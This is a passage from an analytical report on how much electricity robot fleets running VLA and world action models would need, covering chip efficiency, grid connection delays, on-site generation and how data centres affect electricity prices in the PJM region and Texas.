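VLAs are also already small, at 1 to 5 billion parameters according to *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories*, so it may be easier to call them less often than to shrink them further. In *VLA-ULAP*, a small on-board predictor used 0.122 joules per inference, compared with 40 joules for a VLA on a workstation GPU. Using the predictor in place of some VLA calls cut the energy per successful task by about 70%. These figures exclude the chips' idle power, so a server would save this much only if it filled the freed time with work for other robots. One GPU could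 then serve about three times as many robots.

Efficiency gains from newer chips carry over best to vision-language-action models (VLAs), though not completely. Memory speed often limits VLAs, so a chip that does more arithmetic per watt helps only if its memory gets faster too.

Robots have one advantage over text models because a robot running a fixed model needs only a limited amount of computation. π0 needs to run about twice a second, and a faster chip is no reason to run it more often. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* argues that efficiency used to save energy because demand for computation was finite, and that reasoning models have removed this limit because they can always compute for longer.

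### How far power per robot has to fall

The server power available to each robot is:

power available per robot = data-centre capacity for robots ÷ robots working at once

Spencer and colleagues expect manufacturers to ship about 20 GW of AI servers a year by 2030, before cooling. If robots got a tenth of that for ten years, and none of the servers wore out, they would have 20 GW of servers, or 24 GW with cooling at a PUE of 1.2. The table compares this with the data-centre power per robot estimated above, which is 39 watts for a well-shared VLA, 310 watts for DreamZero with one pass and 720 watts with four. The last two columns show how many years of efficiency gains are needed at 35% a year, the recent rate for chips, and at 11%, the rate on GCAM's slow path.

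| Robots working at once | Power available per robot | Model | Cut needed | Years at 35% | Years at 11% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 240 W | VLA | none | 0 | 0 |
| 100 million | 240 W | DreamZero, one pass | 1.3× | 1 | 2 |
| 100 million | 240 W | DreamZero, four passes | 3× | 4 | 11 |
| 1 billion | 24 W | VLA | 1.6× | 2 | 5 |
| 1 billion | 24 W | DreamZero, one pass | 13× | 9 | 25 |
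| 1 billion | 24 W | DreamZero, four passes | 30× | 11 | 33 |

Ten million robots, the number Wood Mackenzie expects by 2035, would have 2,400 watts each, which is enough for any of these models. A billion robots are unlikely before 2050, which leaves enough time for even a 30-fold cut in power use if chips keep improving at 35% a year. At 11% a year, only the VLA fleet and the one-pass fleet would fit by 2050.

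Larger models could easily use up these gains. Moving from a VLA to one-pass DreamZero multiplies the power per robot by eight, which cancels about seven years of chip progress at 35% a year. If the computation per robot also grew by 35% a year, the power per robot would never fall.

### Would better on-board chips bring the computation back?

A more efficient on-board chip eases the battery constraint directly. CREATE, the chip design by Xie and colleagues described above, saves power by lowering the voltage, since a chip's power falls with the square of its voltage. Lower voltage makes some calculations finish too late and come out wrong. A circuit detects implausibly large results and clears them, and a change to the planning model's parameters makes the model less sensitive to the remaining errors. A tiny predictor estimates how certain the robot's controller is about its next action,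 and the chip adjusts its voltage to match.

These methods cut the energy used for computation by an average of 40.6%, and the energy used by the whole chip, including memory, by about a third. Xie and colleagues estimate that this would extend a robot's battery life by 15% to 30%, assuming that the computer uses at least as much energy as the motors. On a humanoid that draws 400 watts, 64 of them for its computer, cutting the computer's power by a third would add only about 6% to the running time. The results also come from simulated circuits and simulated tasks, most of them in the video game Minecraft.

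Saad-Falcon and colleagues, at Stanford and the company Together AI, studied whether small machines could take over work from data centres. They tested more than 20 small models on a million text questions and measured intelligence per watt, which they define as a model's accuracy divided by the power it draws. From 2023 to 2025, the best combination of small model and local chip improved 5.3-fold on this measure, and the share of questions it answered well rose from 23.2% to 71.3%.

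Most of that improvement comes from more accurate answers rather than lower power. Dividing accuracy by intelligence per watt gives an average draw of about 293 watts in 2023 and 171 watts in 2025, a fall of only 1.7 times. The data sheet for the chip used for 2023 dates from 2019, so the hardware gain may have taken longer than two years. Energy per question fell faster than power because newer chips finish sooner.

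Data-centre chips were still 1.4 to 7.4 times more efficient than the local chip when running the same model one question at a time, depending on the chip and the measure. But Saad-Falcon and colleagues point out that personal computers replaced mainframes without outperforming them, once they were good enough for what their users needed.

On-board chips have reached that point for some robots. A Thor can take up to three times as long to respond as a recent server GPU. But when Pohland and colleagues had robot arms box a roll of tape, π0.5 succeeded as often on a Thor as on the older A100. *VLA-HWBench* (2026) describes VLA inference on robots as increasingly feasible on newer chips. For DreamZero, the seven robots sharing a GPU each get about two Thors' worth of computing. If on-board chips also improve by 35% a year, a 130-watt successor to the Thor could match that in two to three years,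 or in about five years with four passes. It would also need enough fast memory for a model of DreamZero's size.

Moving the computation onto the robot would hardly change total electricity use, because server chips would improve too. By the time a 130-watt on-board chip could run one-pass DreamZero, the data-centre power per robot would have fallen from 310 to about 155 watts. Including the small board that stays on the robot, off-board compute would take about 183 watts from the grid, compared with 144 for the on-board chip. The estimates are too rough for this difference to be reliable.

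For a billion robots working at once, moving the computation back on board would take 155 GW off data centres but add about 116 GW to the robots' own draw, measured at the charger. Owners with spare batteries could charge them at night. But developers would return to on-board compute only if they were content with a model that fits on the robot. By then a server could run a model several times larger, and developers who wanted that model would keep using data centres.

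## How fast can power be supplied to new data centres?

Developers can build a data centre in one to two years, but in many places they wait five to ten years for a grid connection. Some plan to generate their own electricity, mostly from gas, but new gas turbines now take about five years to arrive. The delay matters little for the robots that forecasters expect soon. If the ten million humanoids that Wood Mackenzie expects by 2035 each needed 200 watts of server power, they would take up about one month of AI server shipments at the 2030 rate. A billion humanoids would take up more than eight years of shipments at that rate.

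### How fast demand is growing

Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. In its base case, the IEA projects slightly slower growth of 14% a year, from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030.

The IEA's high case, Lift-Off, assumes that manufacturers and governments clear the shortages of chips, electrical equipment and grid connections. In its latest update, the IEA moved this case closer to its base case for the years before 2030. Technology companies are spending more than ever, but manufacturers can make only enough high-bandwidth memory for at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027, roughly what the base case assumes. Equipment makers are also behind on orders, and residents have blocked some projects. The IEA thinks growth after 2030 could exceed its projections, because new factories will have eased the shortages.

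Newer forecasts are higher. The IEA's World Energy Outlook, published in November 2026, forecasts data-centre use of about 1,000 TWh by the end of the decade, according to Stenlund's *Ny prognos* (2026). The research firm Gartner expects over 1,200 TWh by 2030, as IANS reported in *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026* (2026). BloombergNEF's *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026) forecasts 2,354 TWh by 2035, or 7% of world demand.

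| Forecast | 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, base case | 485 TWh | 950 TWh | roughly 1,200 TWh |
| IEA, November 2026 | – | about 1,000 TWh | – |
| Gartner, June 2026 | 447 TWh | over 1,200 TWh | – |
| BloombergNEF, November 2026 | – | – | 2,354 TWh |

The IEA's 2035 figure in the table is converted from the 277 GW in its base case, assuming that data centres keep running at 48% of capacity. Gartner expects 290 GW by 2030. But it warns that grids will not be able to supply the data centres that companies want to build, and its analyst Linglan Wang says "AI capacity is now constrained by power availability". Its forecast may therefore be closer to what data centres would use if they could get the power.

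A widely quoted comparison overstates how much faster data-centre power has grown than grid capacity. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reports a calculation by the insurance broker Howden that power to US data centres has grown by 19% a year since 2000 and grid capacity by 2%. At 19% a year, data-centre power would have increased 77-fold in 25 years. That is hard to reconcile with the 2010s, when US data centres' electricity use stayed flat (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026, *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*). However, 19% is plausible for the last year or two.

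### From a request to a live connection

A developer first asks the local utility or grid operator for a connection of a certain size. Engineers then simulate the grid with the new load to check that it stays secure and to find which lines and substations need upgrading. They do the same for every proposed power plant, so a rush of applications from either solar farms or data centres can delay the other.

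After the study, the utility orders equipment and builds the upgrades. Transformers take two to three years to arrive on average, according to the IEA. New high-voltage lines also need land and permits. If the region doesn't have enough generating capacity, someone also has to build a power plant. The IEA puts the wait for a gas turbine at about five years, and Newkirk and colleagues cite four to seven, depending on the model.

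When the connection goes live, the operator usually fills the building with servers gradually. Many operators reserve more capacity than they need at first because they expect to grow and fear losing their place. Large cloud companies' sites use 75% of their connected capacity on average over a year, and smaller sites that rent out space use 57%. Other customers cannot use the unused capacity they have reserved.

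Queues also contain projects that nobody will build, because developers often apply in several places and build in one. In Texas, requests from large users, about three-quarters of them data centres, rose from 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026, compared with the state's record peak demand of 85 GW. If data centres make up the same share of the present queue, they account for about 170 GW, well above the 114 GW installed worldwide in 2025. Engineers have to study each request, even if the project is never built. Several grid operators now demand larger deposits and proof that a project is ready, and some connect whichever project is ready first.

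A data centre can be built faster than a grid upgrade because one company controls the project and can install servers in stages, while a grid upgrade has to work with thousands of other parts of the system. Rob Gramlich, president of the consultancy Grid Strategies, says that after about 25 years of little growth in demand, US utilities "got out of practice on building new infrastructure". Arshad also quotes Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh, who expects 50% to 60% of data-centre projects to miss the one-to-two-year schedules that developers count on.

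#### Waiting times by region

Few grid operators publish waiting times for large users, so Newkirk and colleagues use the median time new power plants took to connect between 2018 and 2023, which may differ from the time for a data centre. For Europe, *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) collects cases from official reports.

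| Place | Wait or rule |
|---|---|
| Many countries and regions | Up to 5 to 10 years for a grid connection |
| United States, by state | 2.5 to 5 years, going by power plants |
| East Texas and Georgia | About 3 years, going by power plants |
| West London | Utilities warned some housing developers in 2022 that they might wait until 2037 |
| Ireland | New data centres must bring generation or storage to match their full connection |
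| Singapore | The government paused new projects in 2019 and is now allocating another 200 megawatts |

The West London wait came from a local shortage of grid capacity. Britain as a whole had enough electricity, but the lines into the affected boroughs could not carry more. Data centres along the M4 motorway had taken up much of the spare capacity, though population growth and electrification added to the shortage. In Ireland, where data centres used 22% of the country's electricity in 2024, the shortage is national.

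### Gas turbines on site

The most popular way to avoid the wait for a grid connection is to generate power from gas next to the data centre. Developers worldwide plan more than 100 GW of gas plants dedicated to data centres, most of them in the United States.

The IEA finds that a data centre running on its own gas turbines needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its load, because turbines break down and need maintenance. A turbine is available for 85% to 95% of the year, whereas data centres aim for at least 99.999%, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year. Suppose a 1 GW data centre has ten 100 MW turbines, each available 95% of the time and failing independently. All ten would be running only 60% of the time. With 14 turbines, fewer than ten would be running for about four hours a year, and with 16, for about three minutes. All 16 would stop if the one pipeline that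 feeds them failed, so a cautious operator also keeps diesel on site.

The spare turbines are expensive. Some US states sell electricity to large industrial users for as little as US$60 per megawatt-hour, while on-site gas power costs about US$180 to 220 per megawatt-hour if the turbines are available 85% of the time. In Europe, where gas is more expensive, on-site power costs US$190 to 300, compared with the US$150 that industrial users pay on average.

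On-site gas may not be faster either. The leading turbine makers can produce 50 to 60 GW a year, and US buyers alone ordered about 54 GW in 2025, most of it for ordinary power plants. The IEA used satellite images to track 50 GW of on-site projects. Developers had not started work on nearly 90% of that capacity in February 2025, and a year later they had still not started on 75%. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas worldwide by 2030, which would supply 9 to 20 GW of data-centre load after allowing for spare turbines.

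A gas plant could power robots' servers more easily than AI training. In training, thousands of GPUs start and stop together. One training site's load jumped from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second. A fast-starting turbine takes about five minutes to reach full output, so operators need batteries to cover the gap. Thousands of robots send their requests at different moments, so the fluctuations in their demand largely cancel out.

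### Off-grid solar and the value of speed

Newkirk and colleagues asked which power supply is cheapest for a US data centre when the cost of waiting for power is included. The data centre they considered has 100,000 H100 GPUs, trains AI models and needs about 131 megawatts.

The comparison covers a grid connection, a private gas plant with diesel backup, and two designs for off-grid solar farms with batteries. Panels, batteries and chips all work on direct current (DC), but buildings normally distribute alternating current (AC). One solar design therefore converts the electricity to AC and back, while the other keeps it in DC throughout, which needs less equipment and loses less electricity.

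For more than 4,000 locations, the team simulated the weather, the cooling load, the panels' output and the ageing of the batteries. They then searched for the cheapest design that could run the whole site in at least 99% of the hours in a year. The usual way to compare such designs is levelised cost, which is lifetime cost divided by lifetime energy. Newkirk and colleagues added a term for delay:

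speed-adjusted cost = (building and running costs + value of lost computing) ÷ energy delivered

value of lost computing = number of GPUs × idle hours × rent per GPU-hour

The rent is US$2.40 per H100-hour, the market price, and later costs and energy are discounted at 7% a year. The last two columns of the table give the share of US locations where each option has the lowest speed-adjusted cost.

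| Option | Time until power flows | Cost per kWh before adjustment | Lowest cost | Lowest cost if gas takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 2.5 to 5 years | Under 6 cents in East Texas and Georgia | 15% | 9% |
| Gas with diesel backup | 4 years | 25 to 30 cents for small plants, much less for large ones | almost none | 35% |
| Solar and batteries, DC | 2 years | 27 cents in West Texas | 85% | 56% |
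| Solar and batteries, AC | 2 years | 33 cents in West Texas | none | none |

Without the adjustment, the grid is usually the cheapest. The ranking changes because computing time is worth far more than the electricity it uses. At US$2.40 per GPU-hour, leaving 100,000 GPUs idle for a year costs US$2.1 billion. A site with that many GPUs draws about 100 megawatts on average, or nearly 0.9 TWh a year. Paying 27 cents per kWh for solar power instead of 6 cents would add about US$180 million a year to its costs. One year of delay therefore costs about as much as 11 years of that extra expense.

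This calculation probably overstates the cost of waiting. A company that waits for power before buying its GPUs also delays paying for them, so it loses only the profit on the computing, not the whole rent. Newkirk and colleagues tested lower values per GPU-hour and found that solar still beats the grid in half of the locations at US$1.61. If a company's profit per GPU-hour is well below that, the grid is the better option in most places. However, the study leaves out the cost of the grid upgrades that a large data centre requires, and this omission favours the grid.

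The two-year schedule for solar also assumes that the developer finds hundreds or thousands of acres without delay, and that suppliers can deliver DC equipment, some of which is not yet on the market at this scale. Developers, however, plan to burn gas at almost all the on-site projects that the IEA tracks.

Training can stop for a few hours without much harm, so a 99% supply is good enough. That supply falls short for up to 88 hours a year, mostly in long cloudy spells, and the team found no location where the value of computing alone justified 99.9%. If the servers run robots, a shortfall also stops the robots and any work that depends on them, so the site would need a backup generator or a grid connection. But robots on a day shift use most of their server power while the sun is up, so their data centre would need fewer batteries than one that trains models all night.

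### Sites near spare capacity

Some companies build beside an existing power plant or buy its output, which leaves less electricity for other customers. Amazon has contracted for up to 1,920 megawatts from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and Microsoft will buy about 835 megawatts from a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner plans to restart in 2027. Few other idle reactors remain. Technology companies have also announced deals for 45 gigawatts of small modular reactors, a new factory-built type, but the first will not run until around 2030.

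Training can run wherever there is power, but the servers that generate a robot's movements have to be fairly close to it. At 500 kilometres, the round trip through optical fibre takes about 5 milliseconds, which a VLA can tolerate. At 2,000 kilometres the round trip takes 20 milliseconds, about the added delay at which π0.5 did slightly worse in Pohland and colleagues' tests. Developers could therefore look for spare grid capacity within several hundred kilometres of a factory.

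For small fleets, the easiest place to put the servers is the factory. A hundred robots sharing edge servers would need 31 kilowatts for computing, at the 310 watts per robot estimated for a one-pass world action model. That is about as much as 15 electric kettles use, and most factories could supply it through their existing connection. The servers would still add to demand on the regional grid, but the owner wouldn't have to wait for a new connection. A cloud company that served thousands of such factories from one building would have to join the queue for a grid connection.

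### Flexible demand

Utilities build grids to meet demand in the few peak hours each year, so the equipment has spare capacity the rest of the time. The IEA calculates that existing electricity systems could absorb all the data-centre capacity it projects to 2035 if data centres could reduce their demand for 0.1% to 1% of the year, or 9 to 88 hours. Some grid operators are starting to offer faster connections to customers who accept such cuts.

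A data centre can draw less power from the grid by switching to its own batteries or generators, by cooling less for a while, or by postponing its computing or moving it elsewhere. Even ordinary data centres find it hard to postpone work. Companies that rent out space often don't know what their tenants are running, contracts penalise interruptions, and the chips cost so much that leaving them idle loses more money than the electricity saved is worth.

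Robot inference is even harder to postpone, because a robot in the middle of a task needs new movements within about a second. A factory could stop its robots for nine hours a year, much as it stops for maintenance, but the grid operator would choose the hours, often in the middle of a shift. The server operator could instead switch to a lighter model. Replacing a one-pass world action model with a well-shared VLA would cut server power by almost 90%, but the robots would lose some of their skills.

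On-site storage avoids these losses, and for short peaks it is cheap enough to be practical. A robot that needs 200 watts of server power uses 0.8 kWh in a four-hour peak, less than half the capacity of a full-size humanoid's own battery. Four hours of storage for 100 million robots working at once would require batteries that deliver 20 GW and hold 80 GWh. The IEA expects all the world's data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of such batteries by 2030, up from about 5 GW now, so this one fleet would need nearly all of them.

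Batteries would not cover a long emergency. If the 88 hours fell in one cold week, with no chance to recharge, each robot would need 17.6 kWh of storage, about nine humanoid batteries. Diesel or gas generators, which many data centres already have, would have to supply the power.

Robot charging is easier to shift away from peak hours for owners with spare battery packs. In the example where robot and server each use 200 watts, pausing charging during the peak halves the fleet's load on the grid. However, this relieves the factory's grid connection, not that of a data centre in another town.

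### Moratoria and public opposition

In July 2026 New York became the first US state to stop the construction of new data centres, imposing a one-year moratorium while officials study the effect on energy demand. At least 127 other US jurisdictions have similar rules (Korolov 2026, *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*). In the first quarter of 2026, opponents and regulators blocked or delayed at least 75 US projects worth about US$130 billion, roughly as much as in all of 2025. On 3 November, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Arshad).

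In one poll that Korolov cites, 71% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area, up from 42% a year earlier. In a University of Pennsylvania survey, 61% were opposed. People worry most about electricity bills, which are also the reason New York gave for its pause.

Opposition adds delays that engineers can't shorten. Buying turbines or batteries doesn't help a developer in a town that has voted against the building. Servers for robots might partly avoid such restrictions. The governor's announcement describes New York's measure as a moratorium on "hyperscale" (very large) data centres, so a few GPUs in a factory would presumably not count. But voters who object to automation itself would be unlikely to accept a smaller building.

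### The United States, China and Europe

Growth in a country's electricity use is a rough guide to how fast it can add power, since the extra electricity has to be generated and delivered. The IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* forecasts that demand will grow this year by 5.5% in China and close to 2% in the United States. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts growth of 2.3% a year in the European Union to 2030. China also uses much more electricity, roughly 10,000 TWh a year compared with about 4,200 TWh in the United States and 2,700 TWh in the EU. It therefore adds around 550 TWh a year, over six times as much as the United States.

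This measure is unfair to Europe, where electricity demand fell after 2021 and will not regain its 2021 level before 2028. Europe probably has spare generation at many hours and is shorter of grid connections than of power plants. The European Commission wants to triple data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Planned projects would more than double it, but the IEA thinks they will succeed only if the energy constraints ease.

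In the United States, the federal government is trying to speed up permits, and at least 37 states offered tax incentives for data centres in late 2025, but local governments are stopping projects. Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, commissioned a forecast showing that its electricity demand could double within ten years. Marciniak reports that, according to the forecast, even half of that growth would be difficult to meet.

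In China, by contrast, senior officials including President Xi have warned against building too many data centres, and developers have cancelled many projects. The national "East Data, West Compute" programme places data centres in the less crowded west and links them by fibre to the eastern cities. Because of the distance, these western sites suit planning models better than models that generate movements. China is the largest market for industrial robots and also has the fastest-growing electricity supply of the three.

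American developers who choose off-grid solar would also depend on China. China has about 99% of the world's capacity to make lithium iron phosphate batteries, the type in Newkirk and colleagues' designs, so a trade dispute could lengthen the two-year schedule that makes solar attractive.

### How many robots the new power could serve

The table shows how many robots several kinds of new supply could support, based on the data-centre power per robot estimated earlier. The first row is the power needed for one year of AI server shipments at the 2030 rate, including cooling.

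| New supply | Power | Well-shared VLA, 39 W | Middle case, 200 W | World action model, one pass, 310 W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year of AI servers | 24 GW | 620 million robots | 120 million | 77 million |
| A tenth of those servers | 2.4 GW | 62 million | 12 million | 8 million |
| All on-site gas by 2030 | 9 to 20 GW | 230 to 510 million | 45 to 100 million | 29 to 65 million |
| One site with 100,000 GPUs | 131 MW | 3.4 million | 660,000 | 420,000 |

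In the middle case, a small humanoid and its server together use about 1,170 kWh a year, with the robot working eight-hour shifts. If a tenth of each region's yearly growth in electricity use went to robots and their servers, China could add about 47 million robots a year, the United States 7 million and the EU 5 million. At those rates, the United States would take about 14 years to add 100 million robots, and China just over two.

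The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that renewable output will grow by about 1,000 TWh a year, with over 600 TWh of that from solar panels. This is slightly less than the IEA's forecast for yearly growth in world electricity demand. A large robot fleet would therefore need more power plants than forecast, and the plants' builders would order turbines and transformers from the same factories as the data centres.

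## Do data centres raise electricity prices, and would higher prices slow automation?

Data centres raise electricity prices where they are built faster than new power plants and lines, as they have been in parts of the eastern United States. Higher prices would barely affect robot users, because a small humanoid and its server together use about 6 US cents of electricity per hour of work. Doubling the price would add only 1% or 2% to the cost of running the robot. Households and energy-intensive industry would be affected much more, and automation could slow if voters and regulators respond by restricting data centres.

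### How an electricity price builds up

An electricity bill pays for energy, generating capacity and networks.

The energy part covers the cost of running power plants, mostly fuel. In a wholesale market, the grid operator ranks the plants by cost each hour and calls on the cheapest first. The last plant it needs sets the price for all of them. Suppose demand is 100 megawatts (MW), and the operator can call on 60 MW of solar power at no cost, 40 MW of efficient gas at US$35 per megawatt-hour and 20 MW of old gas at US$80. The price is US$35. If a 10 MW data centre opens, the operator needs the old gas plant too, and every customer pays US$80.

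The capacity part pays owners to keep plants available for the hours of highest demand, whether or not the plants run. Network charges pay for lines and substations.

The largest US example is PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in all or parts of 13 states and Washington, DC, according to Power Magazine. Its region includes Virginia's large cluster of data centres. The trade publication Utility Dive reports that wholesale power there cost US$67 billion in 2025, 54% more than the year before. Energy made up 60% of this, transmission 22% and capacity 16%. Capacity costs grew fastest, by 262%, but energy accounted for more than half of the total increase and capacity for about a third. Data centres can raise energy costs by bringing more expensive plants into use, but energy costs also follow the price of gas, which changes for many other reasons.

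### When new demand lowers the price

Building plants and networks accounts for about 40% to 60% of an electricity system's total cost, according to Spencer and colleagues, and this cost hardly changes with how much electricity people use. New demand can therefore make electricity cheaper by spreading the cost over more customers.

Suppose a region's plants and lines cost US$10 billion a year and its customers use 100 TWh a year, so each kWh carries 10 cents of fixed cost. Data centres then add 10 TWh a year. If the existing plants and lines can supply it, the fixed cost falls to 9.1 cents per kWh. If the region has to spend another US$2 billion a year on new ones, it rises to 10.9 cents. It stays at 10 cents if the extra spending is US$1 billion a year, because the new load then costs as much per kWh as the old.

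Data centres look like good customers for a utility because they use electricity steadily, with a load factor (average load divided by peak load) of about 75% to 90%. But many use much less than the capacity they have reserved. A site that reserves 100 MW, peaks at 60 MW and averages 50 MW has a load factor of 83%, yet the utility has to provide for twice the site's average load.

Servers for day-shift robots would also have a low load factor. If they drew full power for eight hours and 30% of it for the rest of the day, their load factor would be 53%. The grid would need as much capacity for them as for servers that ran at full power around the clock, but utilities would sell little more than half as much electricity to run them.

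Spencer and colleagues compared changes in retail electricity prices and demand between 2019 and 2024 across US states, European countries, Japan, Korea and Singapore, and found no clear relationship. US states where demand grew faster did not generally have larger price increases. In much of Europe, prices rose while demand was flat or falling, perhaps because high prices led people to use less. The comparison doesn't control for fuel prices or taxes, and statewide averages can hide local effects. It also ends before higher capacity prices took effect in the PJM region in June 2025.

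### Why Texas traders expect flat prices

Texas has one of the fastest-growing groups of data centres but no capacity market, so plant owners earn money only by selling energy, including at very high prices when supply is short. A coming shortage should therefore raise forward prices, which buyers and sellers agree today for electricity delivered later.

Spencer and colleagues looked at forward prices on 5 March 2026 for peak-hour electricity in northern Texas. Prices varied a lot between seasons but were roughly flat from year to year until 2030. Traders seemed to expect supply to keep up with demand.

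One reason forward prices are flat is that developers are adding solar, wind and batteries quickly. Traders also don't expect most of the data centres waiting for a connection to open, and they give more weight to the price of gas, which often sets the price of electricity. Forward prices are an imperfect forecast, though, because they include a premium for risk and few people trade contracts for distant years. Data centres could also be raising prices even if prices stay flat, since prices might have fallen without them.

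### Capacity prices in the PJM region

PJM buys capacity in an auction, normally three years ahead, based on its own forecast of peak demand. If that forecast is too high, customers in the region pay, whereas in Texas, traders who overestimate data-centre growth lose their own money.

The table uses figures from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). Each delivery year begins in June. The fourth column converts the price into cents per kWh for a customer who uses a constant amount of power day and night.

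| Delivery year | Price per MW per day | Capacity offered but not bought | Price per kWh, steady load | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023/24 | US$34 | 11,270 MW | 0.14 cents | US$2.2 billion |
| 2024/25 | US$29 | 8,530 MW | 0.12 cents | US$2.2 billion |
| 2025/26 | US$270 | 1,020 MW | 1.12 cents | US$14.7 billion |
| 2026/27 | US$329 | 816 MW | 1.37 cents | US$16.1 billion |
| 2027/28 | US$333 | 1,401 MW | 1.39 cents | US$16.4 billion |
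| 2028/29 | US$325 | 1,277 MW | 1.35 cents | US$16.4 billion |

PJM's capacity price rose ninefold when spare capacity nearly ran out. PJM turned down 8,530 MW of offers in its auction for 2024/25 and 1,020 MW in the auction for the following year. A cap has held down the price in the last three auctions, and the price fell slightly in the newest one only because the cap fell.

Even with the price at the cap, the newest auction fell 6,831 MW short of the amount PJM wanted. New plants and upgrades supplied only 525 MW. PJM held the auction about 23 months before delivery, and gas turbines take about five years to arrive, so a high price could hardly have produced a new gas plant in time. *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026), from New Jersey, adds that investors hesitate because they don't know how many data centres will open or how PJM will change its rules.

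PJM also simulated the auction without the cap. The price rose to US$555 in most of the region and US$777 around Chicago, and the total cost rose by US$13.3 billion, but PJM obtained only 77 MW more. Owners might have made different offers without a cap, but the simulation suggests that over such a short period a higher price mostly transfers money to existing plants.

#### How much of the increase comes from data centres

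Monitoring Analytics, the independent market monitor for PJM, attributes US$6.3 billion, or 38%, of the newest auction's cost to data centres, according to Utility Dive. Over the last four auctions, it attributes US$29.4 billion, or 46%, to them. These amounts cover both existing and forecast data centres. The price cap also lowers the amounts, because data centres can't push the price above it.

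In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and colleagues (2026) at SemiAnalysis blame PJM more than the data centres for higher electricity bills. They rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and estimate that errors in it cost customers US$12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They see the design of PJM's capacity auction as the main reason household bills in the region have risen by about 20%.

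The auction report gives some support for this, attributing part of the drop in capacity since 2025/26 to a new way of counting how much each plant contributes. Spencer and colleagues report that the market monitor has also criticised PJM for introducing the new design before fully testing it, and for letting small changes in assumptions move the price a lot.

Both explanations can be right. When supply barely responds to price, a few extra gigawatts of data centres and a few gigawatts of modelling error each raise the price sharply. Part of the increase can then be attributed to either, so it would be wrong to add the US$12 billion to the US$29.4 billion.

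The forecast has since come down. PJM plans a one-time purchase of extra capacity to fill the shortfall. Analysts at the bank Jefferies think it could be as small as 630 MW, down from an initial target of 6,800 MW, according to Howland's *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026). They point to lower utility forecasts for large users. Customers may therefore be paying for data centres that will open late or not at all. Consumer advocates and the market monitor have asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it takes data centres out of the forecast, according to Howland's *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* (2026).

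### Prices around AI data centres

Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian (2026), in *Certificates without Electrons*, tried to separate AI's effect on electricity markets from other influences. They treated the releases of large AI models, such as GPT-3 and Llama 2, as natural experiments. For each release, they compared fossil-fuel generators within 20 miles of the releasing company's AI data centres with generators elsewhere, before and after. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the release. Because the releases happened at different times, they gave each one its own comparison group of places that AI had not yet affected.

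The main data are 35.6 million hourly readings from 2021 to 2023. Two months before a model release, a generator near an AI data centre produced 6.3 megawatt-hours more per hour than it otherwise would have, which Golden and colleagues attribute to training. Two months after the release, it produced 5.2 more. Both increases are 2% to 3% of the average generator's output of 218 megawatt-hours per hour.

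The increase before the release may come from training, but it could also mean that the two groups were already on different trends, which would undermine the comparison. A formal test showed no significant difference in trends. Release dates are also a rough guide to electricity use, because a company's GPUs are usually in use before and after a release.

#### The 25% price increase

The most quoted result is that AI raised wholesale prices by up to 25% in part of the PJM region. Golden and colleagues did not measure this in market prices. They calculated it from the estimated increase in demand:

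price increase in % = demand increase in % ÷ supply elasticity

Supply elasticity is the percentage by which generators raise their output when the price rises by 1%. The higher it is, the less the price rises when demand grows.

The published figures do not fit this formula. For the zone around Chicago, the paper gives an elasticity of 31.64 and a price increase of 25.39%, so demand would have had to grow by about 800%. For a zone covering parts of Ohio and several neighbouring states, it gives an elasticity of 8.13 and an increase of 1.89%, which implies demand growth of about 15%. Supply is more flexible in the Chicago zone, so prices should have risen less there unless demand grew much more. The paper may use a different unit for one of the figures, but the 25% increase is not reliable evidence as published. The estimate of a 13% to 25% rise in retail prices is not reliable either, since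 the team derived it from the 25%.

#### Moving inference to smaller data centres

Golden and colleagues then simulated moving inference from large data centres to smaller ones near users. The demand that AI added in a zone fell from 162 to 4 megawatts. This simulation is the closest the paper comes to addressing the choice between cloud and edge servers for robots.

The simulation spreads the load over many places but does not reduce it. In the paper's model, the price rises linearly with demand, so if forty similar zones each took a fortieth of the load, prices in each would rise by a fortieth as much, and customers as a whole would pay about the same extra. Spreading the load does help where local lines are crowded, or where one more data centre would bring a much more expensive plant into use. Edge servers in factories could help in the same way.

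The paper's title refers to the certificates that technology companies buy to match their yearly electricity use with renewable power. A company can match every kWh over a year and still use power from gas plants on a windless evening, when its demand raises the price for other customers.

### The electricity cost of an hour of robot work

A small humanoid that draws 200 watts and needs another 200 watts in the data centre uses 0.4 kWh per hour of work, which costs 5.6 cents at US$0.14 per kWh.

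The electricity is a small part of what the robot costs. A US$30,000 robot that works eight hours a day for three years, or 8,760 hours, costs US$3.42 an hour before repairs. If eight robots share a GPU that rents for US$2.40 an hour, the market price of an H100 in the study by Newkirk and colleagues, the GPU adds 30 cents an hour per robot.

| Cost per hour of work | At US$0.14 per kWh | At US$0.28 per kWh |
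|---|---|---|
| Robot | US$3.42 | US$3.42 |
| Share of a GPU | US$0.30 | US$0.30 |
| Electricity for the robot | US$0.03 | US$0.06 |
| Electricity for the server | US$0.03 | US$0.06 |
| Total | US$3.78 | US$3.84 |

Doubling the electricity price raises the total cost by 1.5%. The calculation slightly overstates the cost because the GPU's rent already covers some electricity. Electricity would have to cost about US$1.08 per kWh, nearly eight times as much as in the example, to raise the total by 10%.

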